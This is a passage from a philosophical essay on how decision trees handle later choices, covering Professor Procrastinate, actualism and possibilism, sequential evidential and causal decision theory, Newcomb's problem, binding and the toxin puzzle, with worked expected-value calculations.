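The objection is that once the song starts, Ulysses prefers to steer for the Sirens and nothing prevents him. If the rational choice depends on what he wants at the time, sticking to the plan is irrational. McClennen thinks that having adopted a good plan can itself be a reason to follow it. His view is easiest to doubt in the toxin puzzle, where someone wins a prize for intending now to do something she will have no reason to do later.

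Preferences can cause this kind of trouble even when they don't change. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that passes a current through his body and has 1,001 settings, starting at 0. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up one more. But he would also rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with a fortune and in agony. If he follows his preference every week, he ends up in agony. To stop at setting 15, say, he has to keep to a plan even though he would prefer 16.

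Working backwards does not always protect someone with such preferences either. Someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a dollar for each improvement, can make three trades and end up with his original computer and three dollars less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, some versions of this trap catch even an agent who correctly foresees every offer.

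Calling an agent resolute is a claim about how the agent will behave, and it can be false whether or not resoluteness is rational. If Ulysses has settled the matter before he hears the song, holding course is an execution node and he can plan on it, but if he only believes he has settled it, he is a naive chooser. A modeller who assumes that an agent will stick to the plan therefore needs evidence, as for any other forecast.

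### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) devised the standard example in 1978, and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) contains a well-known discussion of it. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, the student will find someone less qualified. The worst outcome is that he accepts and never writes it, because then the student gets no comments. He can write the review, but he tends to put things off.

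Let accepting and writing be worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0. If p is the probability that he writes the review after accepting, the two replies he can give today are worth:

Accept: 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p

Decline: 5

He should accept only if p is above 0.5. A naive Procrastinate compares 10 with 5 and accepts. A sophisticated one who has kept three in ten similar promises might put p at 0.3. Accepting is then worth only 3, so he should decline.

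The threshold depends on how bad a broken promise would be. Suppose accepting and not writing would ruin the student's career and has a value of −90. Accepting is then worth 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90, and p has to exceed 0.95. If he is certain to write, the value of not writing makes no difference.

### Actualism and possibilism

Moral philosophers disagree about what Procrastinate ought to do. Possibilists hold that a person ought to do an act if it belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over the rest of his life. Actualists hold that he ought to do whatever would turn out best, given what he would do afterwards. Both sides usually assume there is a definite fact about how he would act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). Here the fact is that he would not write the review, which amounts to setting p at 0. Actualists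 therefore tell him to decline, and possibilists tell him to accept and then write.

A possibilist can be certain that he won't write the review and still think that he ought to accept, because writing it is in his power. Unlike him, a naive chooser wrongly expects to write it.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. According to possibilism, Procrastinate ought to accept even though accepting will bring about the worst outcome, however bad that outcome is. Possibilists reply by distinguishing what he ought to do without qualification, which is accept and write, from what he ought to do given that he is not going to write, which is decline.

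Fred Feldman argues similarly about advice. He grants that a friend who knows Procrastinate should tell him to decline, but denies that this makes the advice true. If a child always does the opposite of what you tell him, you should not tell him to turn right, even if hundreds of lives depend on his turning right.

This may save possibilism as a theory of obligation, but it gives a modeller what she needs from actualism. Someone deciding whether to accept, knowing that he will not write, needs advice that is conditional on not writing. Christopher Woodard gives a similar example that involves no moral duty. Smith would benefit from a flight, but she is afraid of flying and would not board even if she bought a ticket. This seems to bear on whether she should buy one. Michael Zimmerman replies for the possibilists that she still controls whether she boards. That is true, but she would still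 waste the money if she bought the ticket.

Actualism faces the opposite complaint, that it lets people off too easily. It implies that Procrastinate has no duty to help, merely because he is unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today, and will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualists answer that the ten deaths really would follow, and that ignoring them is too serious a flaw in a theory.

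Jackson and Pargetter soften this answer. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, they separate evaluating options from choosing the set of options. If the options are accepting and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline. If they are whole courses of action, he ought to accept and write. He cannot do both, but he can still avoid doing wrong by accepting and writing. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they explain that if he did this, it would be false that he would not write after accepting. The reason for declining would then disappear.

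A drawback of the view is that he ought to accept and write, but it does not follow that he ought to accept. Critics also complain that the view does not tell him which set of options to act on. This seems to me the harder problem to avoid for anyone building a model, since choosing the set is the same task as placing the decision nodes.

The way a model divides the options can mislead too. Suppose someone can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, in decreasing order of value, and would kill someone if he did not gamble. If the model lists only gambling and not gambling, he ought to gamble, although going to work would be better. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that he also ought to go to work when the model lists all three options. This is a practical reason to list the three separately.

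### Acts that a present intention would secure

Several philosophers take a middle position, that a later act is an option now only if the agent could form an intention now that would lead to it. Possibilists, as PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* formulates their test, require only that the agent would perform the act under some available schedule of intentions. Procrastinate could intend today to accept the review and, next week, intend to write it, so writing it passes the possibilists' test even if nothing he intends today would lead him to write it.

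The middle position differs from simple actualism when the agent could remove the obstacle now. Suppose Procrastinate would accept only to harm the student with a false promise, but would write the review if he decided today to accept and write it. On simple actualism, he should decline, because if he accepted, he would not write the review. On Goldman's revised view of 1978, he should accept and write it, because he can drop the malicious plan now.

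She reached this view through a case about simultaneous acts. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck, and her options, from best to worst, are:

1. Stay in lane and don't accelerate.
2. Change lanes and accelerate.
3. Change lanes and don't accelerate.
4. Stay in lane and accelerate, which means hitting the truck.

She is about to do the third. If she assumes she will change lanes, she should accelerate. If she assumes she won't accelerate, she should stay in lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates while staying in lane and hits the truck. Acts that an agent settles at the same moment therefore belong in one decision node, and she should not use a forecast of one to choose another.

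Douglas Portmore's version, securitism, also requires the attitudes behind the act to be reasonable. If you could avoid eating pizza tonight only by convincing yourself that your life depended on it, you cannot now secure a healthy dinner in his sense.

Critics including Jean-Paul Vessel, in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015), object that securitism has the same faults as actualism. If Procrastinate's character is so bad that no present intention would get the review written, securitism also implies that he has no duty to accept. Defenders reply that he should treat later acts he cannot secure now like the acts of another person. Timmerman describes a hybrid view with a separate practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. In this practical sense, a person sometimes ought to do something wrong now to prevent a worse wrong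 later.

Jacob Ross raises a different problem with an example in which kidnappers are going to corrupt Sally's character. No intention she forms today would ensure that she kills nobody in five years, though she could ensure that she kills only one person instead of two. When the day comes, she will still be able to refrain from killing anyone. Portmore's view implies that, as of today, she ought to kill one person on that day, but that once the day arrives she ought to kill nobody. Ross revises the view so that, even as of today, she ought to kill nobody. A decision tree can avoid the conflict by treating the killing as a prediction at today's node and including "kill nobody" among the options at the later node.

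In practice, an intention often makes a later act more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose the probability p that Procrastinate writes the review is 0.3 if he only says yes, and 0.7 if he also sets Thursday aside for it. Accepting is then worth 3 without the arrangement and 7 with it, while declining is worth 5. The model should list accepting with and without the arrangement as separate options today, and treat the writing as a chance event. An intention that guarantees the act is the special case where p is 1.

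### Extending EDT and CDT to sequences

Procrastinate's later behaviour matters only through its effects. In cases with a predictor or a hidden illness, an agent's later behaviour can also be evidence about a fact that is already settled. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) work out what EDT and CDT recommend to an agent who acts, observes something, and acts again. The agent's surroundings have a hidden state, such as the contents of a box, which can affect both what she does and what she observes.

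Let h be everything that has happened so far, a her next act, e what she observes after it, and u(e) the utility of that observation. The value of the act under a given policy is:

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | …) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The sum runs over the possible observations, and V(h, a, e) is the value of following the policy from that point on, or zero once the sequence is over. There are three ways to fill in the probability:

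| Version | Probability of the next observation |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e \| h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e \| h, a, the policy's later acts) |
| Causal | P(e \| h, do(a)) |

Action-evidential theory uses only the next act as evidence. Policy-evidential theory also uses what the agent would do later. CDT has no separate policy version, because an intervention on a later act provides no evidence about the hidden state and cannot affect an observation that comes before it.

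Everitt and colleagues accept a policy only if, after every possible history, the act it prescribes has the highest value given what the policy prescribes later. All three versions are therefore sophisticated in Strotz and Hammond's sense, including the one that conditions on a whole policy. They recommend the following:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
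| Newcomb's problem | One-box | One-box | Two-box |
| Newcomb with a contract | Don't sign, one-box | Don't sign, one-box | Sign, one-box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | Don't look, one-box | Don't look, one-box | Indifferent about looking, two-box |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | See the doctor, don't pet | Skip the doctor, don't pet | See the doctor, pet |

Before the prediction, the agent can sign the contract, which costs $300,000 and commits her to paying $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Taking the second box would then lose her $1,000 instead of gaining her $1,000, so a causal agent who signs will one-box. The predictor will foresee this, so she expects $700,000. If she does not sign, she will two-box. Everitt and colleagues put the chance of a full box in that case at 50%, so she expects $501,000 from refusing. She should sign if she thinks that chance is below 69.9%, and an agent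 who knows that she will two-box should think it is far lower. An evidential agent would one-box anyway and expects $990,000 without the contract.

An evidential agent who is offered a free look into the opaque box before choosing refuses. She would take both boxes once she saw the contents, as she would if both were transparent. Under the action-evidential version, looking is worth $501,000 and not looking is worth $990,000. Under the policy-evidential version, the policy of looking and then taking one box whatever she sees is also worth $990,000. But after seeing the million she would prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and take both boxes, so Everitt and colleagues exclude that policy. A resolute agent could look and still take one box.

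### Where the two evidential versions disagree

The two versions of EDT differ only in the doctor example. Half of all agents have the parasite. Seeing a doctor cures it but lowers utility by 4, while an untreated infection lowers utility by 10. Among agents who skip the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten, but infected ones meet one only 20% of the time and otherwise fall ill at once. Petting the kitten adds 1 to utility. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with 0.2.

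Both evidential versions advise against petting, since it is a sign of infection. An agent who meets a kitten and leaves it alone has only a 1/21 chance of being infected. For the action-evidential version, skipping the doctor is worth:

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.29

This is worse than the doctor's fee of 4. The policy-evidential version also conditions on the plan to leave any kitten alone, which in Everitt and colleagues' calculation lowers the chance of falling ill at once from 0.4 to 10/31. Skipping the doctor is then worth:

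(10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (−10/21) ≈ −3.55

So the agent stays at home. In effect, before any kitten has appeared, she treats the fact that she would leave one alone as a sign that she is healthy.

This result depends on the model giving agents who fall ill at once a second act, which has no consequences and whose two versions each have a probability of one half. Conditioning on a policy means keeping only the histories that fit it, so this act removes half of the cases of immediate illness. Without this act, the chance of falling ill at once is 20/41, skipping the doctor is worth about −5.12, and the policy-evidential version recommends the doctor too. Agents who never meet a kitten automatically fit the policy of leaving kittens alone, and in this example they are all infected.

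A modeller could instead condition on the agent's disposition. If 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones are disposed to leave kittens alone, an agent with this disposition has a 20% chance of infection, and skipping the doctor is worth −2. This result supports Everitt and colleagues' verdict much better than their own calculation does. A modeller who conditions on a policy therefore has to specify whether the evidence is the disposition itself or only a history that fits it.

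The causal version depends on a different choice, namely what the modeller puts in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that the modeller can merge all the hidden states into one without changing the probabilities of acts and observations. The evidential versions then give the same advice as before, but the causal version agrees with the action-evidential one. In Newcomb's problem, this would mean leaving out the contents of the box and recording only that one-boxers find the million 99% of the time. An intervention on the act would then appear to bring about the million, and CDT would recommend one-boxing because the model left out the fact that the box was already full or empty.

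## Removing every decision node after the act is fixed

A LessWrong essay on Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor defines the determinism point as the moment after which all of an agent's later acts are fully determined. After that point, the essay gives her no decision nodes and models her as part of the environment, whether an unbreakable commitment or the laws of physics fixed her acts, and even if she feels that she is making a fresh decision. It therefore treats the person in front of the boxes like Ulysses after his crew have tied him to the mast, when nobody would draw a decision node for him at the moment the song begins.

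On this view, she decided before the scan. The decision node is the last time she thought about Newcomb's problem, or a similar problem, and settled whether she strictly follows CDT.

### From a submitted program to a person

The essay supports this rule with three variants of the problem on which one-boxers and two-boxers are supposed to agree. In "Newcomb v2.0" you write a program that will choose for you. A human programmer reads it, correctly works out what it will do, and fills the boxes accordingly. You should submit a program that takes one box, because it earns $1,000,000, while a program that takes both earns $1,000.

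In v3.0 the program plays many rounds. In some the programmer fills the boxes by forecast, and in others at random, and an input tells the program which kind of round it is in. Suppose that the two kinds are equally common and that a random filling includes the million half the time. The four possible programs earn:

| Program | Forecast rounds | Random rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box if forecast, both if random | $1,000,000 | $501,000 | $750,500 |
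| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Always both boxes | $1,000 | $501,000 | $251,000 |
| Both if forecast, one box if random | $1,000 | $500,000 | $250,500 |

The first program is best, and again both camps can accept this.

In v4.0 a virus has disabled the computers. You hand in your code, sit down at a screen with two keys, and press whichever key your code would have chosen. Someone checks your key presses against the code, and if you deviate, you have to start over. You should write the same code as before and press the keys accordingly. You are now doing what the program did, and according to the essay you are only executing a decision you made when you wrote the code.

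The last step, which extends the argument from programs to people, is the weakest. You don't press the other key because a mismatch would earn you nothing and waste your time, but you could. Like a penalty in a contract, this discourages you without preventing you, so pressing the key is still a decision, though an easy one. Newcomb's problem doesn't have even this penalty, since two-boxers don't have to start again.

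The rule produces a tree with one decision node, placed before the scan, where the agent settles on one box or both. If she settles on one, the predictor fills the opaque box, and she takes it and gets $1,000,000. If she settles on both, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000. There are no other branches, so no path leads to $1,001,000.

Someone who plans to settle on one-boxing and switch later is already a two-boxer. The essay compares this person to a program with two instructions, one to answer "I will 1-box" when asked about the problem and one to take both boxes when facing it. Anyone who reads the whole program can see that it will take both boxes. Similarly, a woman who has always called herself a one-boxer but takes both boxes will find $1,000, because she only believed that she believed in one-boxing.

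The essay concedes that people may not be able to choose what they believe, but sets this aside as a question outside decision theory. It advises people to convince themselves to one-box as well as they can. The concession is a bigger problem for the rule than the essay admits. If the early node represents being convinced by an argument, and the agent cannot control whether it convinces her, then she is not deciding there either. The rule would then place her decision at a point where she may have no choice, rather than at the later point where she seems to have one.

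### The case for the rule

The rule does remove the appearance of backward influence. In its tree, the agent's decision comes first, the prediction depends on it, and the act follows, so ordinary expected utility is enough. The rule also treats people and programs alike. A finished program will do what its code makes it do, so nobody asks what it should do. According to the essay, there is no reason to ask this about a person whose acts are equally fixed.

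To show that the two camps disagree only about where the decision is, the essay imagines that the predictor's equipment fails and that you phone two decision theorists, a one-boxer and a two-boxer, for advice:

- The brain scanner is broken, so the predictor asks which kind of person you are and pays $1,000,000 for "one-boxer" and $1,000 for "two-boxer". Both friends tell you to say "one-boxer".
- The scanner is broken, and the predictor fills the boxes according to your answer and leaves. Both tell you to say "one-boxer" and then take both boxes, for $1,001,000.
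- The scanner works, but it reveals only what you would do without outside influence. You promise to do whatever your friends agree on, and they tell you to take both boxes.

In the third case, you hand the decision to your friends, who make it after the scan and whom the predictor has not scanned. EDT also recommends taking both boxes here, because an act chosen by your friends is no evidence about what you would have done alone.

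But one-boxers and two-boxers already agreed about decisions made before the prediction. They disagree about what to do at the boxes, and the rule removes this disagreement by denying that there is anything to decide there. A two-boxer can accept every variant and still ask what a person should do if she is deliberating on Tuesday with the boxes in front of her.

### Binding

The essay claims that after the determinism point you physically cannot decide, whether or not you ever committed to anything. It does not recommend committing yourself in advance. Other writers remove later decision nodes only when the agent has done something to prevent those decisions.

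Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion a value of −10. Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece will not influence whether she takes the others. Each piece then makes her better off whatever she does later, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

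Planning to stop after a million pieces does not help Eve, because she will have the same reason to take the next piece. But if she can irrevocably bind herself to taking only the first hundred, she can stay in the Garden and get almost the whole apple. Once bound, Arntzenius and colleagues say, she "will have no future decisions". They think rational people should welcome the ability to bind themselves but are not irrational if they lack it.

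Meacham distinguishes two things this ability might be. An agent might have extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome that some complete strategy would have produced. Or she might have the same options as everyone else and enough willpower to carry out any plan. He argues that only the extra options help someone who always follows CDT or EDT. If a plan conflicts with her theory at a later node, she would have to stop following the theory to carry it out, however much willpower she has.

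In a decision tree, binding is an extra branch at an early decision node that bypasses the later ones. If the agent has no such branch, or does not take it, the later nodes remain.

Schwarz applies this to the boxes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. If ideally rational agents can bind themselves and learn of the problem before the prediction, they will bind themselves to one-boxing. They will later take one box, "but they wouldn't decide to one-box", because they would be executing a plan. He thinks nobody can rationally decide to one-box once facing the boxes, though a rational person might still do it. He therefore agrees with the essay about the bound agent, but an agent who has not bound herself still has a decision to make, and he thinks she should take both boxes.

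### If all of nature is deterministic

If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the universe a thousand years ago settle everything you will ever do. Your determinism point is then before your birth, and the rule removes every decision node from your life, including the early node where you were supposed to settle on one-boxing and every decision about an umbrella.

According to the essay, an agent who loses her free will at the scan may still have had it before, and no perfect predictor of people could exist if people had absolute free will all the time. Its rule therefore needs a world in which a person's decisions are open up to some moment and completely determined afterwards. Such a world is conceivable, but a scan would not cause the change, because it only records the state of a brain. If two people have identical brains in identical rooms and the predictor scans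 only one of them, any laws that determine what the scanned person will do also determine what the other will do.

In the essay's final scenario, the predictor has examined every particle in the observable universe and knows which books people will write in the future. The agent realises that what matters happened years ago, when she read an article about a similar problem and made up her mind. But if the laws of physics allow someone to calculate the future from today's particles, they also allow someone to calculate today from the particles of fifty years ago, before she had read anything, so the day she made up her mind was no more open than today.

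A commenter in another LessWrong discussion runs into the same difficulty with this timeline: the subject starts in a deterministic state at time 0, the predictor makes its forecast at time 1, and the subject deliberates at time 4 and chooses at time 5. The commenter objects to placing a decision at time 4 because the outcome is already settled by then, and places one at time 0.5 instead. But the subject has been in a deterministic state since time 0, so the same reasoning rules out a decision at time 0.5.

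Meacham describes a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. A causal agent who can bind herself still takes both boxes and gets only $1,000, since nothing she does can influence the forecast. Moving her decision to before the prediction cannot rescue the rule, because she did not exist then.

One could restrict the rule to acts that the agent's later deliberation cannot change. It would then apply to the bound agent and, from the programmer's point of view, to the submitted program, and determinism alone would not remove any decision nodes. But it would no longer apply to someone who first thinks the problem through after the scan, a case the essay's rule was meant to cover.

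### Accuracy just below 1

The essay discusses only an infallible predictor. According to the essay, this case is important because we can make an ordinary predictor as accurate as we like "without changing the nature of the problem". But the essay's rule applies only when the later acts are perfectly determined. If we read the rule as being about accuracy, it removes the late decision when the predictor never errs, but not when the predictor errs once in a million times.

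At the early node, almost nothing changes between these two predictors:

| Accuracy | Settle on one box | Settle on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999999 | $999,999 | $1,001 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

At the late node with the fallible predictor, CDT recommends taking both boxes by a margin of $1,000. Under the rule, CDT has nothing to recommend there if the predictor is perfect. A one-in-a-million difference in accuracy seems too small to matter this much. *Against Newcomb* (2025) reports general agreement that the predictor's exact accuracy does not affect which strategy is rational, provided it is high enough. Wolpert and Benford point out that Nozick's original statement of the problem requires only high accuracy, which is how he excluded backward causation.

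In any case, the agent could not tell whether she faced a perfect predictor or a slightly fallible one. In the version of the problem that the essay takes from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor has been right 100 times out of 100. A predictor that is 99% accurate has a 37% chance of such a record (0.99¹⁰⁰).

A defender could reply that the rule depends on whether the agent's acts are determined, not on how accurate the predictor is. On this reading, an agent whose acts are fully determined has no late decision, even if the predictor is right about her only 60% of the time. This avoids the jump, but it makes the predictor irrelevant to the rule and brings back the problem about deterministic worlds.

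The defender might do better to allow for small chances. Suppose an agent has bound herself to one-boxing, but a twitch of her hand has a one-in-a-million chance of making her take both boxes. The twitch is not a decision, so a modeller can replace the later decision node with a chance node and give the twitch its probability, as with a sophisticated chooser who is unsure what she will do. As that probability goes to zero, the model approaches one with a single branch.

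Small chances sometimes matter. Arntzenius and colleagues note that binding helps Eve only if it is extremely robust. If she has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each piece she meant to refuse, she will almost certainly take infinitely many and lose her place in the Garden. Perfect and nearly perfect binding have different results here because the offers never run out, whereas Newcomb's problem has only one late act.

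Advice can also change sharply without certainty. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, treats the problem as a game in which the agent is unsure about the order of moves. A risk-neutral agent takes one box when her confidence in the predictor is above a threshold and both boxes when it is below.

A simple calculation of this kind shows how low the threshold can be. Let m be her probability that the box's contents will match her choice as if the predictor moved after her, and suppose that otherwise they are set independently. One-boxing is better if:

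m × (1,000,000 − 1,000) > (1 − m) × 1,000

This holds when m is above 0.001. At exactly 0.001 the two acts are equally good, so the advice changes but the value of following it does not jump.

### Hearing of the problem for the first time

Many people in Newcomb's problem would never have thought about it before the predictor arrived, but according to the essay, their earlier decision need not have been about boxes. If you once decided that being rational means winning more resources, you thereby decided to one-box, even if you had never heard of the problem.

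But two-boxers also want to win, and they think taking both boxes is how to do it. Someone who has resolved to be rational and win has not chosen between the two camps, because they disagree about what that resolution requires. If she has never thought about anything more specific to the problem, the model has no early decision node for her. The rule then implies that she never decided at all, even if she spends an hour at the boxes comparing the arguments.

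Schwarz asks whether people should bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, without knowing whether they will ever face the problem. He doubts that this would help in general, and gives a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has tried to detect what you would do in the original problem. She puts the million in the opaque box if you would have taken both boxes there, and leaves it empty if you would have taken one. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. People who would two-box in the original then get $1,001,000, and people who would one-box get $1,000.

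Suppose you will face one of the two problems, with probability r for the original, and both predictors are perfect. The two dispositions are worth:

Disposed to one-box in the original: 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r)

Disposed to two-box in the original: 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r)

The one-boxing disposition is better if r is above about 0.50025. A commenter on Schwarz's blog argues that r is much higher in real life, since people often reward those they judge trustworthy and rarely punish them for it. Schwarz replies that this argument depends on simple assumptions about what people value. People also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so cases that look like Newcomb's problem in terms of money may not be like it in terms of utility.

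The commenter may well be right about how often people reward trustworthiness, but the essay's early decision would still depend on a forecast about which problems the agent will meet. The essay's tree omits this forecast because it contains only the original problem.

### Deliberating after the scan

In a LessWrong post, Nina makes a similar diagnosis but a different recommendation. She argues that asking what to choose at the boxes is like asking what an already wired circuit should output. In her view, an act is not free if someone can predict it better than chance no matter how hard you try to prevent this.

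She says that if I predict you will get out of bed tomorrow, my being right proves nothing, because you were not trying to prove me wrong. But if I bet you $100,000 that I can predict which side of the bed you will get out of with more than 75% accuracy over 30 days, and I win, then you were not choosing freely. If you had chosen by tossing a fair coin each morning, I would have had about one chance in 380 of winning.

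Her test lowers the threshold from perfect accuracy to any accuracy reliably better than chance. But it measures whether a person can make herself unpredictable, not whether she can act for reasons, which even the predictable chess player can do.

Nina recommends two-boxing to anyone who is free. Someone who is not free has nothing to choose, so a person who is unsure should ignore the possibility that they aren't free and take both boxes. She applies the same reasoning to a game in which an algorithm has sorted people into groups of cooperators and groups of defectors. If everyone in a group cooperates, each gets $100. If only some defect, the defectors get $200 each and the cooperators get nothing. If everyone defects, nobody gets anything. Nina says a free person should defect, even though the groups of cooperators do better.

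Her argument from uncertainty assumes that an unfree person's reasoning makes no difference. But if the predictor has correctly worked out how she will reason, her being persuaded to take both boxes means that one of them is empty. A causal decision theorist will answer that her reasoning did not cause the box to be empty. But this reply depends on causal decision theory and does not follow from her lack of freedom.

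She agrees with the essay that committing to one-boxing beforehand would be worthwhile, but asks how anyone is supposed to do it, since merely saying "I pre-commit" achieves nothing. The question is fair, because the essay's early node requires people to have made some such commitment, perhaps without noticing.

A commenter on her post defends the late choice by comparing it to arithmetic. Many calculators print 83 when someone enters 71 + 12, and anyone who knows arithmetic can predict this. But the answer is 83 because that is the sum, not because anyone predicted it. In the same way, a person's reasoning determines her act even if a predictor already knows what she will do. If someone told her that her answer would be 5, she could choose 6 to prove them wrong.

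Nina replies that it would be meaningless to discuss whether a calculator should print 83 or 84. She is right about calculators, but unlike a calculator, the person at the boxes compares her options and takes the one with better consequences, as her response to a change in the payoffs shows. Her deliberation after the scan therefore still settles her act.

An article by Constructor Theory makes a related point about an automaton and a perfect simulation of it, which both use the same reasoning to conclude that they should open only one box. The article denies that a perfect predictor would conflict with free will, which it defines as the capacity to create knowledge to make a choice. Such knowledge is unpredictable only in that nobody can have it before someone creates it, which seems compatible with a simulation creating it first and the person creating it again later.

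None of this shows that one-boxing is right. Nina's commenter also claims that a person's choice controls the predictor's past conclusion. A causal decision theorist can agree that deliberation produces the act but deny that it controls the prediction.

*Does dissolving Newcomb's Paradox matter?*, a reply to Nina on the same forum, separates choosing in the moment from choosing what kind of agent to be. It agrees with her that with a perfect predictor, no choice in the moment matters to decision theory. The choice of what kind of agent to be remains because it comes before the prediction, and the reply argues that decision theory should study that choice. Nina mostly agrees, but complains that people on LessWrong switch between the two without saying so. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes calling the study of what kind of agent to be "commitment theory", so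 that nobody mistakes it for a rival account of choosing in the moment.

Commenters on the reply also discuss what happens if the predictor announces its forecast. One thinks the agent can still do whatever she likes, and that the predictor has to fit its forecast to her behaviour. Another suggests that if working out the best act would take a lot of time and effort, she might reasonably skip the work and do what the predictor forecast. In that case she can treat her act as already determined. An agent who knows only that a forecast exists cannot do this, because she still has to work out what she will do.

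## Placing the decision before the act

Someone who has made up her mind before the scan has nothing left to decide at the boxes, whether or not determinism is true. Spohn builds his models around this possibility by giving the decision and the act separate nodes, so the decision can come long before the act and have other effects in the meantime. His clearest example is the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers to pay for an early decision.

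### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, and a brain scanner will check whether you do. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and you are free to change your mind after he pays you.

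If you plan to pocket the million and leave the toxin, you don't intend to drink it. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning fails for the same reason. Hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink would give you a separate reason to drink, but the contract forbids this, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. Kavka also rules out evidence that people who drink are more likely to have won, by stipulating that either you are the first to receive the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers.

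Kavka concludes that you can't form the intention to drink, or could do so only with extreme difficulty. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself, and the million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. In the same way, a large reward for believing something doesn't enable you to believe it against the evidence.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument that you can't win the money. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no good reason to drink the toxin and a substantial reason not to. You can see this tonight, and nobody can intend to do something that she rightly believes to be irrational in this way, so you can't form the intention needed to win.

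### Deciding at noon or before midnight

In Spohn's version, a scientist offers only $10,000, and the toxin makes you ill for a few hours. Suppose you would pay $500 to avoid the illness. If you decide at noon tomorrow, with the glass in front of you, the causal graph has two separate chains:

decision → drinking → illness

scan → reward

The decision comes too late to affect the scan. If q is the probability that you have won the reward, drinking is worth $10,000q − $500 and not drinking is worth $10,000q, so you should leave the toxin alone. If you decide before midnight, the decision has two effects:

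decision → scan → reward

decision → drinking → illness

With a perfect scanner, deciding to drink is worth $9,500 and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. If the scanner is right with probability r, deciding to drink is better when:

10,000r − 500 > 10,000(1 − r)

This holds when r is above 0.525. The threshold has the same form as in Newcomb's problem, with the $500 illness in place of the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up. With Kavka's reward and the same illness, the threshold would be 0.50025.

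Spohn thinks only the second graph fits the request, because the scientist asked you to decide by midnight. The next day you empty the glass "without wasting any further thought".

It would be better still to decide to drink, collect the money and then not drink. The corresponding plan in Newcomb's problem conflicts with the predictor's accuracy, because the predictor forecasts the act. The scanner detects only your intention, so its reading is still correct if you change your mind in the morning. Spohn rules out deciding to drink and then not drinking, because being decided in his strong sense includes refusing to reconsider. The toxin puzzle so understood depends entirely on whether you can be decided in that sense.

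### One decision behind the prediction and the act

Spohn draws the same graph for Newcomb's problem:

decision → prediction → money

decision → taking the boxes → money

CDT can now evaluate the decision. Because the decision causes the prediction, CDT recommends deciding on one box, as it does for any early decision that an accurate predictor detects. Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976, but he changed his view after the two-boxers' standard complaint, that the predictor rewards irrationality, began to sound self-pitying to him.

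Spohn denies that this is EDT under another name, and explains the difference with three stories about smoking. In the true story, smoking causes cancer, so you shouldn't smoke. In the second, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. If you have the desire, you may as well smoke, even though smokers get cancer more often. In the third, the desire itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. Spohn says that if you are rational, you will neither have the desire nor smoke. He counts a correlation as relevant only when the agent's own decision or desire is the common cause, whereas a simple version of EDT would also tell you not to smoke in the second story.

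The third story supports his view less than he suggests. If you already have the desire, it is already harming you, and refusing a cigarette doesn't help. The advice not to smoke makes sense only for someone who can still avoid the desire. Similarly, the advice drawn from his graph for Newcomb's problem is for someone who has not yet decided and whose decision the predictor will detect.

### What the graphs allow

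Spohn calls these graphs "reflexive" because they represent the agent's own decisions as causes of her acts. Every act node has exactly one parent, which must be a decision node, so rain can make you take an umbrella only by affecting your decision. Every decision node must have at least one act among its children.

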